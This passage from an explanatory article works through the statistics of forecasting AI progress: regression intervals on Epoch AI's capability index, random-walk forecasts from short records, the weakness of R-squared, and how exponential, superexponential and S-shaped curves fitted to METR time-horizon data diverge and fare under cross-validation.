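$$b = \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}.$$

The typical distance of the points from the line is the scatter,

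$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum e_i^2}{n-2}},$$

where $e_i$ is the distance of point $i$ from the line. The divisor is $n-2$ because a line passes exactly through any two points, so only the remaining points give information about scatter. The *standard error* of the slope, roughly the amount by which it would vary by chance, is then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}}.$$

For the first five record models, the ingredients are:

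| Model | Years from the average date | Points from the average score | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | −0.429 | −7.06 | −0.88 |
| o1 | −0.166 | −1.03 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.119 | 0.93 | −0.79 |
| o3 | 0.163 | 3.36 | 1.01 |
| o3-pro | 0.313 | 3.81 | −0.71 |

The products of the first two columns add up to 5.05, and the squares of the first column add up to 0.3505, so the slope is 5.05 ÷ 0.3505 = 14.4. The squared distances from the line add up to 4.77. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a scatter of 1.26 points, and the standard error of the slope is 1.26 ÷ √0.3505 = 2.13.

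A 95% interval normally extends about two standard errors either side. With five points the multiplier is 3.18, because the scatter is itself a guess based on very little data. That gives 14.4 ± 6.8. The same steps for all 13 models give a much narrower range:

| | First 5 | All 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, points a year | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| Sum of squared distances from the line | 4.77 | 14.71 |
| Scatter, points | 1.26 | 1.16 |
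| Sum of squared date distances, years² | 0.35 | 3.39 |
| Standard error | 2.13 | 0.63 |
| Multiplier for 95% | 3.18 | 2.20 |
| 95% interval | 7.6 to 21.2 | 12.8 to 15.6 |

The lower end of the early interval, based on five models, is barely more than half the estimated rate. If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, those five models are consistent with a doubling time anywhere from less than three months to eight months. Using all 13 models narrows the range to between 3.8 and 4.7 months.

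### Why the span of dates matters

A one-point error in one model's score changes the slope between two models by 12 points a year if they came out a month apart, but by only half a point a year if they came out two years apart.

Between the two fits above, the standard error shrank by a factor of 3.4, while the scatter hardly changed. Having 2.6 times as many points accounts for a factor of 1.6, and having them further from the average date accounts for 1.9. More points also reduce the multiplier that converts the standard error into a margin of error, but adding releases within a short period is still a poor substitute for waiting. Thirteen evenly spaced records within the first nine months would have fixed the rate to within 3.1 points a year at a scatter of 1.16, compared with 2.7 for five records spread evenly over the full 21 months.

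This is also why a line through "the latest few models" is so unstable. Fitting the last five records gives 9.7 points a year as of Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 (95% interval 4.2 to 15.2), and 18.9 as of GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026 (11.7 to 26.1). Both intervals include the long-run rate of 14.2, so the estimate could have nearly doubled in five months without any change in the underlying pace.

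### What the interval leaves out

The calculation assumes that every score is exact, that every model is an independent draw and that the trend follows one straight line throughout, but none of these assumptions is quite true.

Each ECI score is an estimate. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5's score a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress. The strongest models' scores are hard to estimate because these models have nearly solved many of the tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy model of FrontierMath's hardest tier, in which a score of 50% determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4.

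The scatter around the line includes only the part of this error that differs from model to model. The intervals for the record models imply a typical error of about 1.4 points, more than the observed scatter of 1.16, so the models probably share much of the error. For instance, if the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, all the recent models get scores that are too high, and the line is too steep even though the points lie close to it.

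In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced its method for estimating these errors with a Bayesian one, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as better justified. The new method starts with a wide range of possible values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, then narrows those ranges using the test results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so those two scores have no error, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

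Even a good interval can miss the effect of a technical choice. The new method can't handle perfect scores, so Epoch AI counts 100% as 99.9%, which is 6.9 in log-odds. Counting it as 99% would give 4.6. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) drew attention to this choice. Individual models' scores can also change. Jaeho Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Epoch AI's figure in November was 169. The change of method may explain part of the difference.

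The models aren't independent either. OpenAI made 10 of the 13, and o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro each followed a record model of the same name by about two months. If a company's good or bad luck carries over to its next model, the 13 records contain less information than 13 unrelated ones would. There is little sign of this in the data, where the correlation between one record's distance from the line and the next one's is only 0.03, but 13 points are too few to estimate a correlation well. If the true correlation were 0.5, the real standard error would be nearly one and a half times the calculated one.

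Formulas based on past scatter don't account for a change in the trend itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. A forecaster who fitted a line just before then would have been wrong by far more than its standard error suggested. Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, complains more generally that forecasters almost always express uncertainty as error bars, usually by assuming bell-curve noise and estimating its size, and that most uncertainty can't be quantified.

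### Predicting the next model

An interval for the rate doesn't say where the next record should fall. That takes a *prediction interval*, which is wider because the next model will also scatter around the line. For a least-squares line, the prediction interval at time $t$ is

$$\hat y(t) \pm k\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}},$$

where $\hat y(t)$ is the height of the line and $k$ is the multiplier for the chosen probability. Under the root, the 1 stands for the scatter of the new model, $1/n$ for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with distance from the average date, so the interval widens into the future. For 31 December 2026, the 13 record models give a 90% interval from 167.3 to 172.5.

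Epoch AI also allows for error in the scores:

1. It makes 500 versions of the index by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing from the original data at random so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
2. It fits a frontier line to each version, with its own intercept $a_d$, slope $b_d$ and scatter $s_d$.
3. It puts a bell-shaped distribution around each line. This is a Student-*t* distribution, $F_{\nu_d}$, whose heavier tails allow for the small number of points.
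4. It averages the 500 distributions and takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The probability that the next record falls below a score $y$ is therefore

$$F(y \mid t)=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{d=1}^{500}F_{\nu_d}\!\left(\frac{y-a_d-b_d t}{s_d}\right).$$

For the end of 2026 this gives a range from 166.2 to 176.3 around a central value of 169.9. That is almost twice as wide as the simple interval, even though the formula treats each of the 500 lines as exact and so leaves out the last two terms under the root. It also reaches much further above the line than below it. (Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in November was almost exactly at the upper limit for that date, though on the recalculated index.)

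Like the simpler interval, this one assumes that the next model belongs to the same trend. Epoch AI's interval for models without reasoning had an upper limit of about 139.2 in mid-December 2024. That week OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which scored 142.7.

### How forecasts from short records have performed

A least-squares fit assumes that scatter around the line is temporary, so a disappointing model has no effect on later ones. That assumption may be wrong for technology, because a lost year of research could leave every later system behind where it would have been.

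Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built their forecasts on this second assumption. They studied the costs of technologies and treated the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a *random walk with drift*:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, because each year starts from wherever the previous one ended.

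To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they averaged the last $m$ yearly changes and extended that rate from the latest value. If $\hat K$ is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the typical forecast error, in units of $\hat K$, is

$$\sqrt{\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}}\;\times\;\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m-3}} .$$

Under the first root, the term $\tau$ comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated rate. It grows quickly with the horizon and shrinks as the record gets longer. The second root is the price of having to estimate the size of the shocks, and the formula only works if $m$ is more than 3. These are the typical errors for records of three lengths:

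| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Farmer and Lafond tested this on real cost histories. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, industrial chemicals, solar panels and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they forecast costs after a past date using only the six years of data up to then (five yearly changes). This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

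The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks are correlated, so a good year tends to follow a good year. When Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year, with a weight of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. Estimating the weight directly from the cost histories gave only about 0.25, and they couldn't fully explain the gap. Errors also shrank when they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as expected if each technology's underlying rate is stable.

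Extrapolation can be useful even though trends can break, as long as the error estimates include the breaks. Farmer and Lafond's estimates do, since some of the 53 trends they studied broke. But the forecast ranges are wide even with a long record. Solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year, yet with 33 yearly changes in the data, Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, so forecasts for AI may be especially uncertain.

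Farmer and Lafond used the full histories to pick the 53 improving technologies, which weakens the test because a forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones would keep improving. They report that removing various data sets made little difference to the basic results.

Switching to another forecasting method may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on the total amount of a product made so far. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between two forecasts that extend the same history is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

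The ECI is too new for an analysis of yearly changes, but three-month changes show how much the choice of assumption matters. From 12 September 2024 to 12 June 2026, the best score rose by 0, 6.0, 4.8, 2.5, 5.1, 3.5 and 3.9 points in successive quarters, an average equivalent to 14.8 points a year. If the record is a random walk, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is 7.4 to 22.1 points a year, about five times as wide as the 12.8 to 15.6 from the least-squares line. The wider interval is probably too wide, because the first quarter shows no gain only because o1 missed the cut-off by five days, and the low correlation between neighbouring records suggests that most of the scatter is temporary. Still, the narrower interval assumes that the scatter is temporary, and 21 months of data can't properly check that.

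### Why a high R-squared is weak evidence

Charts of AI progress often include an $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. A high $R^2$ doesn't mean that the rate of progress is known precisely. It is 0.98 for all 13 record models and 0.94 for the first five, but the rate estimated from those five could have been anywhere from 7.6 to 21.2.

Almost any series that keeps rising has a high $R^2$, and a list of records can only rise. A straight line fitted to 1, 2, 4, 8, which doubles at every step, has an $R^2$ of 0.92, and one fitted to 1, 2, 2.5, 2.7, which is levelling off, has an $R^2$ of 0.91. An $R^2$ above 0.9 is therefore not evidence of whether progress is accelerating or levelling off.

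$R^2$ also rises over time even if the scatter around the trend line stays the same. As the scores climb, their total variation grows, so the scatter makes up a smaller share of it. It is more useful to report the scatter in points and the standard error of the slope.

### What 3, 5, 10 and 20 points can support

The table below gives the 95% margin of error on the rate for records with the same scatter as the 13 on the ECI. In the middle column, a new record arrives every 53 days, the actual average, so more points also cover a longer period. In the last column, the points are spread evenly over 21 months, regardless of how many there are.

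| Points | One record every 53 days | Spread over 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 72 points a year | ± 12 |
| 5 | ± 8.0 | ± 2.7 |
| 10 | ± 2.0 | ± 1.5 |
| 20 | ± 0.7 | ± 1.0 |

Three points can show that scores rose and by how much on average, but they can't give a useful margin of error, because only one point is left to show the scatter after fitting a line. If the scatter is known from a longer series of the same kind, three points over 21 months give a much narrower margin, about ± 1.8.

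With five data points, the precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on the length of the period they cover. Over seven months, we can distinguish a rate of 14 points a year from zero, but not reliably from 7 or 20. Over 21 months, we can estimate the rate precisely enough for the estimate to be usable.

Ten points fix the rate to within about 15% if the trend is straight and the errors are independent. That is enough to forecast some months ahead with a realistic uncertainty interval. Choosing between a straight line and a gentle curve takes more points, because the two differ mainly at the ends of the data.

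With twenty points, random scatter is a minor problem, and the neglected sources of error matter most. Collecting twenty points at one record every 53 days would also take two years and nine months, which is longer than reasoning models have existed.

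## Comparing curves: exponential, superexponential and S-shaped growth

The calculations so far assumed a straight line through either the scores or their logarithms. Other curves can fit the same points equally well but give quite different forecasts, so a precise rate only helps a forecaster who has also chosen the right curve.

### Five candidate curves

Most claims about the pace of AI describe one of five curves. In the formulas below, $h$ is a quantity such as the time horizon, $t$ is the date, and the other letters are constants to estimate from the data. The last column gives the yearly growth as a proportion of the current value. When this proportion rises, the doubling time shrinks.

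| Curve | Formula | Proportional growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $h = a + bt$ | $b/h$, falls as $h$ grows |
| Exponential | $h = Ae^{kt}$ | $k$, constant |
| Quadratic in the log | $\ln h = a + bt + ct^2$ | $b + 2ct$, rises steadily if $c$ is positive |
| Hyperbolic | $h = A/(t_0 - t)^q$ | $q/(t_0 - t)$, becomes infinite at the date $t_0$ |
| S-curve | $h = K/(1 + e^{-r(t-m)})$ | $r(1 - h/K)$, falls to zero at the ceiling $K$ |

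The quadratic (with a positive $c$) and the hyperbola are both superexponential, but the quadratic gives a finite value for every date, while the hyperbola has no values after $t_0$.

Two milestones can't tell any of these curves apart. Suppose the time horizon was 1 hour in year 0 and 2 hours in year 1. Here is one curve of each type that matches both points exactly:

| Curve | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
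|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Quadratic in the log | 1 | 2 | 5.7 | 23 | 128 |
| Hyperbolic, $q = 1$ | 1 | 2 | infinite | – | – |
| S-curve, ceiling of 10 | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

On a hyperbola, each doubling takes a fixed share of the time left before $t_0$. The share is 50% if $q$ is 1, 29% if $q$ is 2 and 21% if $q$ is 3. If the next doubling will take four months, the curve becomes infinite in 8, 14 or 19 months, respectively. A handful of points can hardly determine $q$, so anyone who quotes a date for such a "singularity" should also say how they chose $q$.

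A system that could handle tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that if anyone builds such a system, growth in the horizon must at some point become faster than exponential. We can't infer from this when growth will speed up, and an infinite horizon wouldn't mean unlimited ability.

### Why an S-curve hides its ceiling

Near its start, an S-curve is almost exactly exponential. Let $x = Ke^{r(t-m)}$, which is an ordinary exponential. The S-curve can then be written as

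$$h = \frac{x}{1 + x/K} .$$

While $x$ is small compared with the ceiling $K$, the denominator is close to 1 and $h$ is close to $x$. Early data can determine $x$, but many combinations of ceiling and inflection date give the same $x$. For example, doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later by one doubling time leaves $x$ unchanged.

The next table compares an exponential with two S-curves that begin in the same way, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with a ceiling of 100:

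| Doublings so far | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 24.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 39.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 56.1 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 83.7 |

After four doublings, the curve with the lower ceiling is only 14% below the exponential. METR's estimate for GPT-5 shifted by 55% when METR changed its tasks, so a 14% gap would be undetectable in its data. Even at the inflection point, where $x = K$, the S-curve is at half the exponential's value.

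One reason METR gives for not fitting an S-curve to its time horizons is that the data cover only the left side of the curve, so small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. METR also calls the S-curve a poor fit, which is too strong. An S-curve with a distant ceiling fits as well as the exponential does, although the data barely constrain where that ceiling is.

The inflection date is less uncertain than the ceiling. Making the ceiling 1,000 times higher delays the inflection by about ten doublings, or just under six years if the horizon doubles every seven months. Someone who doesn't know whether the ceiling is a week or a decade of work could still give a useful range of dates, if growth before the inflection stays at the same rate.

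Epidemiologists face the same problem when they forecast the peak of an outbreak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, which closed its schools on 11 March 2020 and imposed a strict lockdown three days later. By 29 March the curve of active cases was clearly bending. Castro and colleagues fitted a model in which people can enter and leave confinement, catch the disease, and recover or die. It matched the past well, but plausible parameter values led to opposite forecasts. In 26% of them the epidemic peaked, and in the other 74% it kept growing, though more slowly.

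Their formulas show how both outcomes can fit the same bend. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - \gamma$ per day, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $\gamma$ the rate at which infected people recover or die. Once people are moving in and out of confinement at steady rates, growth settles at

$$\frac{\beta p}{p+q} - \gamma ,$$

where $q$ is the rate at which people enter confinement and $p$ the rate at which they leave. With the median values from the Spanish fit (0.425 for $\beta$, 0.021 for $\gamma$, 0.062 for $q$ and 0.007 for $p$), infections double every 1.7 days at first and every 31 days in the long run. If $p$ were below about 0.0032 instead of 0.007, the final rate would be negative and the epidemic would die out. The growth curve bends downwards in both cases.

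Forecasts remained uncertain even with perfect data. Castro and colleagues generated noise-free data from their own model, for an epidemic that confinement would slow but never stop. A fit to the growth phase still produced a wide range of possible futures, with a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. More days of data didn't always narrow the range. Spain's actual peak came around 18 April, after the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March.

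*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, similarly reports that the estimate of the total number of cases converged only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But outside knowledge helped. Mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May, so the turning point was probably earlier than that, and fixing it at a plausible date made the estimate converge.

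Nobody has identified an equivalent of the mosquito season for AI. The epidemic models are still useful as a warning about slowdowns, because a trend that bends can continue as slower exponential growth instead of reaching a ceiling. This might happen in AI if developers added compute more slowly.

### An exponential and an S-curve through METR's data

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential curve for METR's time horizons. Using 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, they found a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). They also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which both fitted poorly. They deliberately tried no curves more flexible than these, because the exponential already had an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 with two parameters and they thought a more flexible curve would probably *overfit*, or match accidents in the sample that later data won't repeat.

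The curves they declined to fit included a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. The ordinary exponential is a special case of this curve, so the double exponential always fits past data at least as well, and a slightly better fit would be weak evidence for it.

A simple curve is a sensible default for 12 data points, but leaving out the alternatives doesn't rule them out. There were already hints of an upward bend. OpenAI's o3, the last model in the data, lay significantly above the long-run line (p = 0.006). After METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the trend since 2019 looked slightly less straight on a log scale.

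Ge and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a later version of the same data. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. The curve's inflection point was on 6 June 2025. The two teams disagreed mainly because Kwa and colleagues minimised the squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised it in the horizon itself.

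On an ordinary scale, the longest horizons dominate the fit. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds is wrong by a factor of 60, but its squared error in minutes is only 3.9. Missing GPT-5's 138-minute horizon by two minutes, or 1.4%, produces about the same squared error. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is 5.9 doublings and the second only 0.02. Ge and colleagues' S-curve therefore mainly describes the eight models released in the 14 months from September 2024, and the first five years of data barely affect it.

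Neither method is wrong in itself, but least squares works best when the typical error is about the same size at every point. Errors in time horizons are closer to being proportional to the horizon, which favours fitting the logarithm. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 61 hours wide, while the estimate for GPT-2 could not plausibly be off by hours.

Ge and colleagues measured fit by the mean squared error in the horizon:

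| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |

Ge and colleagues warned against treating the gap as decisive. METR had optimised its exponential for errors in the logarithm, so judging it by errors in minutes puts it at a disadvantage. The S-curve also has a third parameter, and they tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. They described continued exponential growth as plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

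However, the S-curve does imply a testable forecast, which is that horizons will level off at between about 3.1 and 4.6 hours. The ceiling of a symmetrical S-curve is twice its height at the inflection point. Here the inflection point falls on 6 June 2025, between the releases of o3 in April and GPT-5 in August, whose horizons on METR's original tasks were 94 and 138 minutes. The curve passes close to the points, so its height on that date must have been between those two values.

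METR's later estimates all exceed even the upper figure:

| Model | Release | Estimated time horizon | Multiple of 4.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | about 9 |

METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before Ge and colleagues released their paper. The estimate used the same tasks as their data, so including Opus 4.5 would have raised the curve's ceiling. A single noisy estimate just above the ceiling wouldn't refute the curve, but later estimates are harder to dismiss. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally because METR has so few long tasks. But even the lower end of that estimate's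 interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

The last row comes from a November 2026 update, for which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on a set of tasks that included much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The choice of tasks affects the horizon somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of nine.

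The long-run exponential's forecast was also too low. According to Cotra, it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, around half of what METR measured in November. That is an error of about one doubling after a year, compared with at least three for the S-curve.

### Growth as a series of S-curves

The failure of the simple S-curve doesn't settle Ge and colleagues' broader argument, which is that exponential growth may consist of several S-curves in a row. They modelled the time horizon of a reasoning model released on date $d$ as

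$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big),$$

where $b$ stands for the quality of the base model and $r$ for the quality of its reasoning. Each is an S-curve with its own inflection point, and the two constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the scale. Multiplying the two reflects the idea that good reasoning is worth more on top of a good base model.

Suppose three such components multiply together, and each grows by the same percentage until it levels off. On a log scale, the total grows at its full rate until one component levels off, then at two thirds of that rate, then at one third, and finally not at all. The trend can stay straight on a log scale only if new components replace those that level off. Ge and colleagues conclude that an exponential forecast is in effect a forecast of further breakthroughs, and that choosing between the curves means judging whether another advance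 as large as reasoning is coming.

This is a good argument against trusting a trend line without knowing what drives it, but we can't tell from it how many components remain. In the combined model, the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then fell below it. By November the exponential was too low, so the combined model's forecast was too low as well, though probably by less than the simple S-curve.

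The argument also appeared as a position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, under the more confident title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. This version adds a call for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts.

### Four curves with the same past

Both teams fitted their main curves in two stages, first estimating a time horizon for each model and then drawing a curve through the horizons. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, does both at once. It assumes that each task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes people, plus a random component, and that models' abilities follow a chosen curve over time. Like Epoch AI's new method for the ECI, the calculation starts from wide ranges of possible values and narrows them.

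The reanalysis tried four curves for ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law that could bend either way, and an S-curve. Ability corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the straight line means exponential growth. It gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. All four curves fitted METR's results about equally well, but their forecasts of when models will reach two time horizons at a 50% success rate were far apart:

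| Curve for ability | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

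The dates predicted by the straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months for the shorter horizon and by two and a half years for the longer one, which some forecasters link to the full automation of programming. The 95% interval for each date assumes that the curve is right, so a reader who saw only the first row would think the second date was known to within about 14 months either way.

The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the range assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it. This is a fairer verdict on hyperbolic forecasts than a poor or a good fit would be. (Kwa and colleagues' poorly fitting hyperbola covered older data and only one kind of hyperbolic curve.)

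A METR staff member replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while the reanalysis had used only the models in METR's revised set. The staff member guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. The author then refitted all four curves to the combined data. They still fitted about equally well, but the early models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve could easily follow. The author thought it reasonable, and probably preferable, to leave the early models out.

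Equal fit to the past is also a weak test of how well the curves forecast. The reanalysis scored each curve by how well it predicted individual results when fitted to the others, including later ones, so a curve could score well and still forecast poorly.

A second dispute concerned the 80% time horizon. The reanalysis claimed that METR overstated it about tenfold by measuring success on a task of typical difficulty rather than on a random task of the same length, which is what matters in practice. Average success across random tasks is lower because hard tasks reduce it more than easy ones raise it. METR staff replied that their method fits all tasks of a given length together, so it is closer to measuring success on a random task, and the author withdrew that part of the claim.

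A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably disagreed because the reanalysis treated guessed task lengths the same as measured ones. Where METR had both, only about 60% of the guesses were reportedly within a factor of three of the measured time.

Disputes about the level of a trend matter less for long forecasts than disputes about its shape. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, reaching a month-long horizon would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would delay the date by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

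### Testing curves on data they haven't seen

A flexible curve can always match the past at least as well as a simpler version of itself. *Cross-validation* removes this advantage by fitting each curve to part of the data and measuring how well it predicts the rest. For a forecast, the data being predicted should come later than the data used for the fit.

The record models on the ECI show why this matters. Take the first five, up to o3-pro in June 2025, and fit both a straight line and a quadratic. Then compare their predictions with the records of the next six months. Repeat the test with the first eight models, up to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025:

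| Data used | Curve | Sum of squared errors on the past | Typical error over the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 models | Straight line | 4.8 | 1.8 points |
| First 5 models | Quadratic | 2.6 | 3.9 points |
| First 8 models | Straight line | 8.0 | 2.0 points |
| First 8 models | Quadratic | 5.3 | 4.5 points |

The quadratic matches the past better both times and predicts the future about twice as badly. It bends downwards because o1 scored above the trend early on. After five models, the best-fitting quadratic peaks in August 2025 at about 147.8 points and then declines, although GPT-5 scored 150.00 that month and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.06 in November. Someone who picked the curve with the smallest error would have announced a plateau. (The scores are those of September 2026, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different numbers.)

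Epoch AI applied this kind of test on a larger scale in its April 2026 report, to find out whether progress had accelerated. It used four measures:

- the ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, built from individual questions on several tests, including FrontierMath and competition problems
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks

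It fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas, $y$ is the score, or the logarithm of the time horizon, and $t$ is the number of years since the first model:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | stays constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the others | can jump and change once |
| Piecewise line | one line, with a bend if the data justify it | can change once |
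| Line with a logarithm | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$, $c \geq 0$ | rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$, $c \geq 0$ | rises steadily |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, $p > 1$ | rises, depending on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$, $c > 0$ | rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a single straight line on that scale means exponential growth in hours. The exponential curve on that scale is a double exponential in hours, which Kwa and colleagues had decided against.

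The test used an *expanding window*, which works like this:

1. Fit every curve to the data up to a starting date. This was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that each curve had at least four or five points.
2. Predict the later data and record the errors, both for the next model alone and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months.
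3. Add the next observation to the window, refit the curves and predict again.
4. Continue to the end of the data and average the errors.

Epoch AI chose in advance to use the six-month errors as its main test. A shorter period would hardly test a forecast, and a longer one would leave too few windows in such a short history. Choosing in advance prevented it from picking whichever period gave the most interesting answer.

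It repeated the whole analysis with four versions of the data. The first contained only record models and the second only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third listed the best score available on each day. The fourth did the same but drew straight lines between records, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

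Epoch AI tested how secure each ranking was by removing one observation at a time or, in the daily versions, a block of 10% of the days. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the group of best performers. This is a useful check on whether the result depends on one model, though Epoch AI describes it as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

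Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models a one-off jump and a pace two to three times as fast, performed best across them. But several superexponential or otherwise accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The test is better evidence that progress has sped up since 2023 than it is for any account of how progress will continue. Two straight lines imply that the faster pace is now steady, whereas a quadratic implies that it is still increasing.

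A single line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch AI suggests two possible explanations for the lack of acceleration. One is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The other is that the index has only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a change that began so near the start of the data would be easy to miss.

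The agreement among the other three is weaker evidence than it seems. All of them concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because computers can check the answers. The ECI and the mathematics index also share some benchmarks.

Models may have progressed differently on work that computers can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap at one date, and that gap could be closing quickly or slowly.

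None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and only the reasoning split and the piecewise line can show progress slowing later. The report therefore tests acceleration against steady progress, and it provides little evidence for or against an S-curve like Ge and colleagues'.
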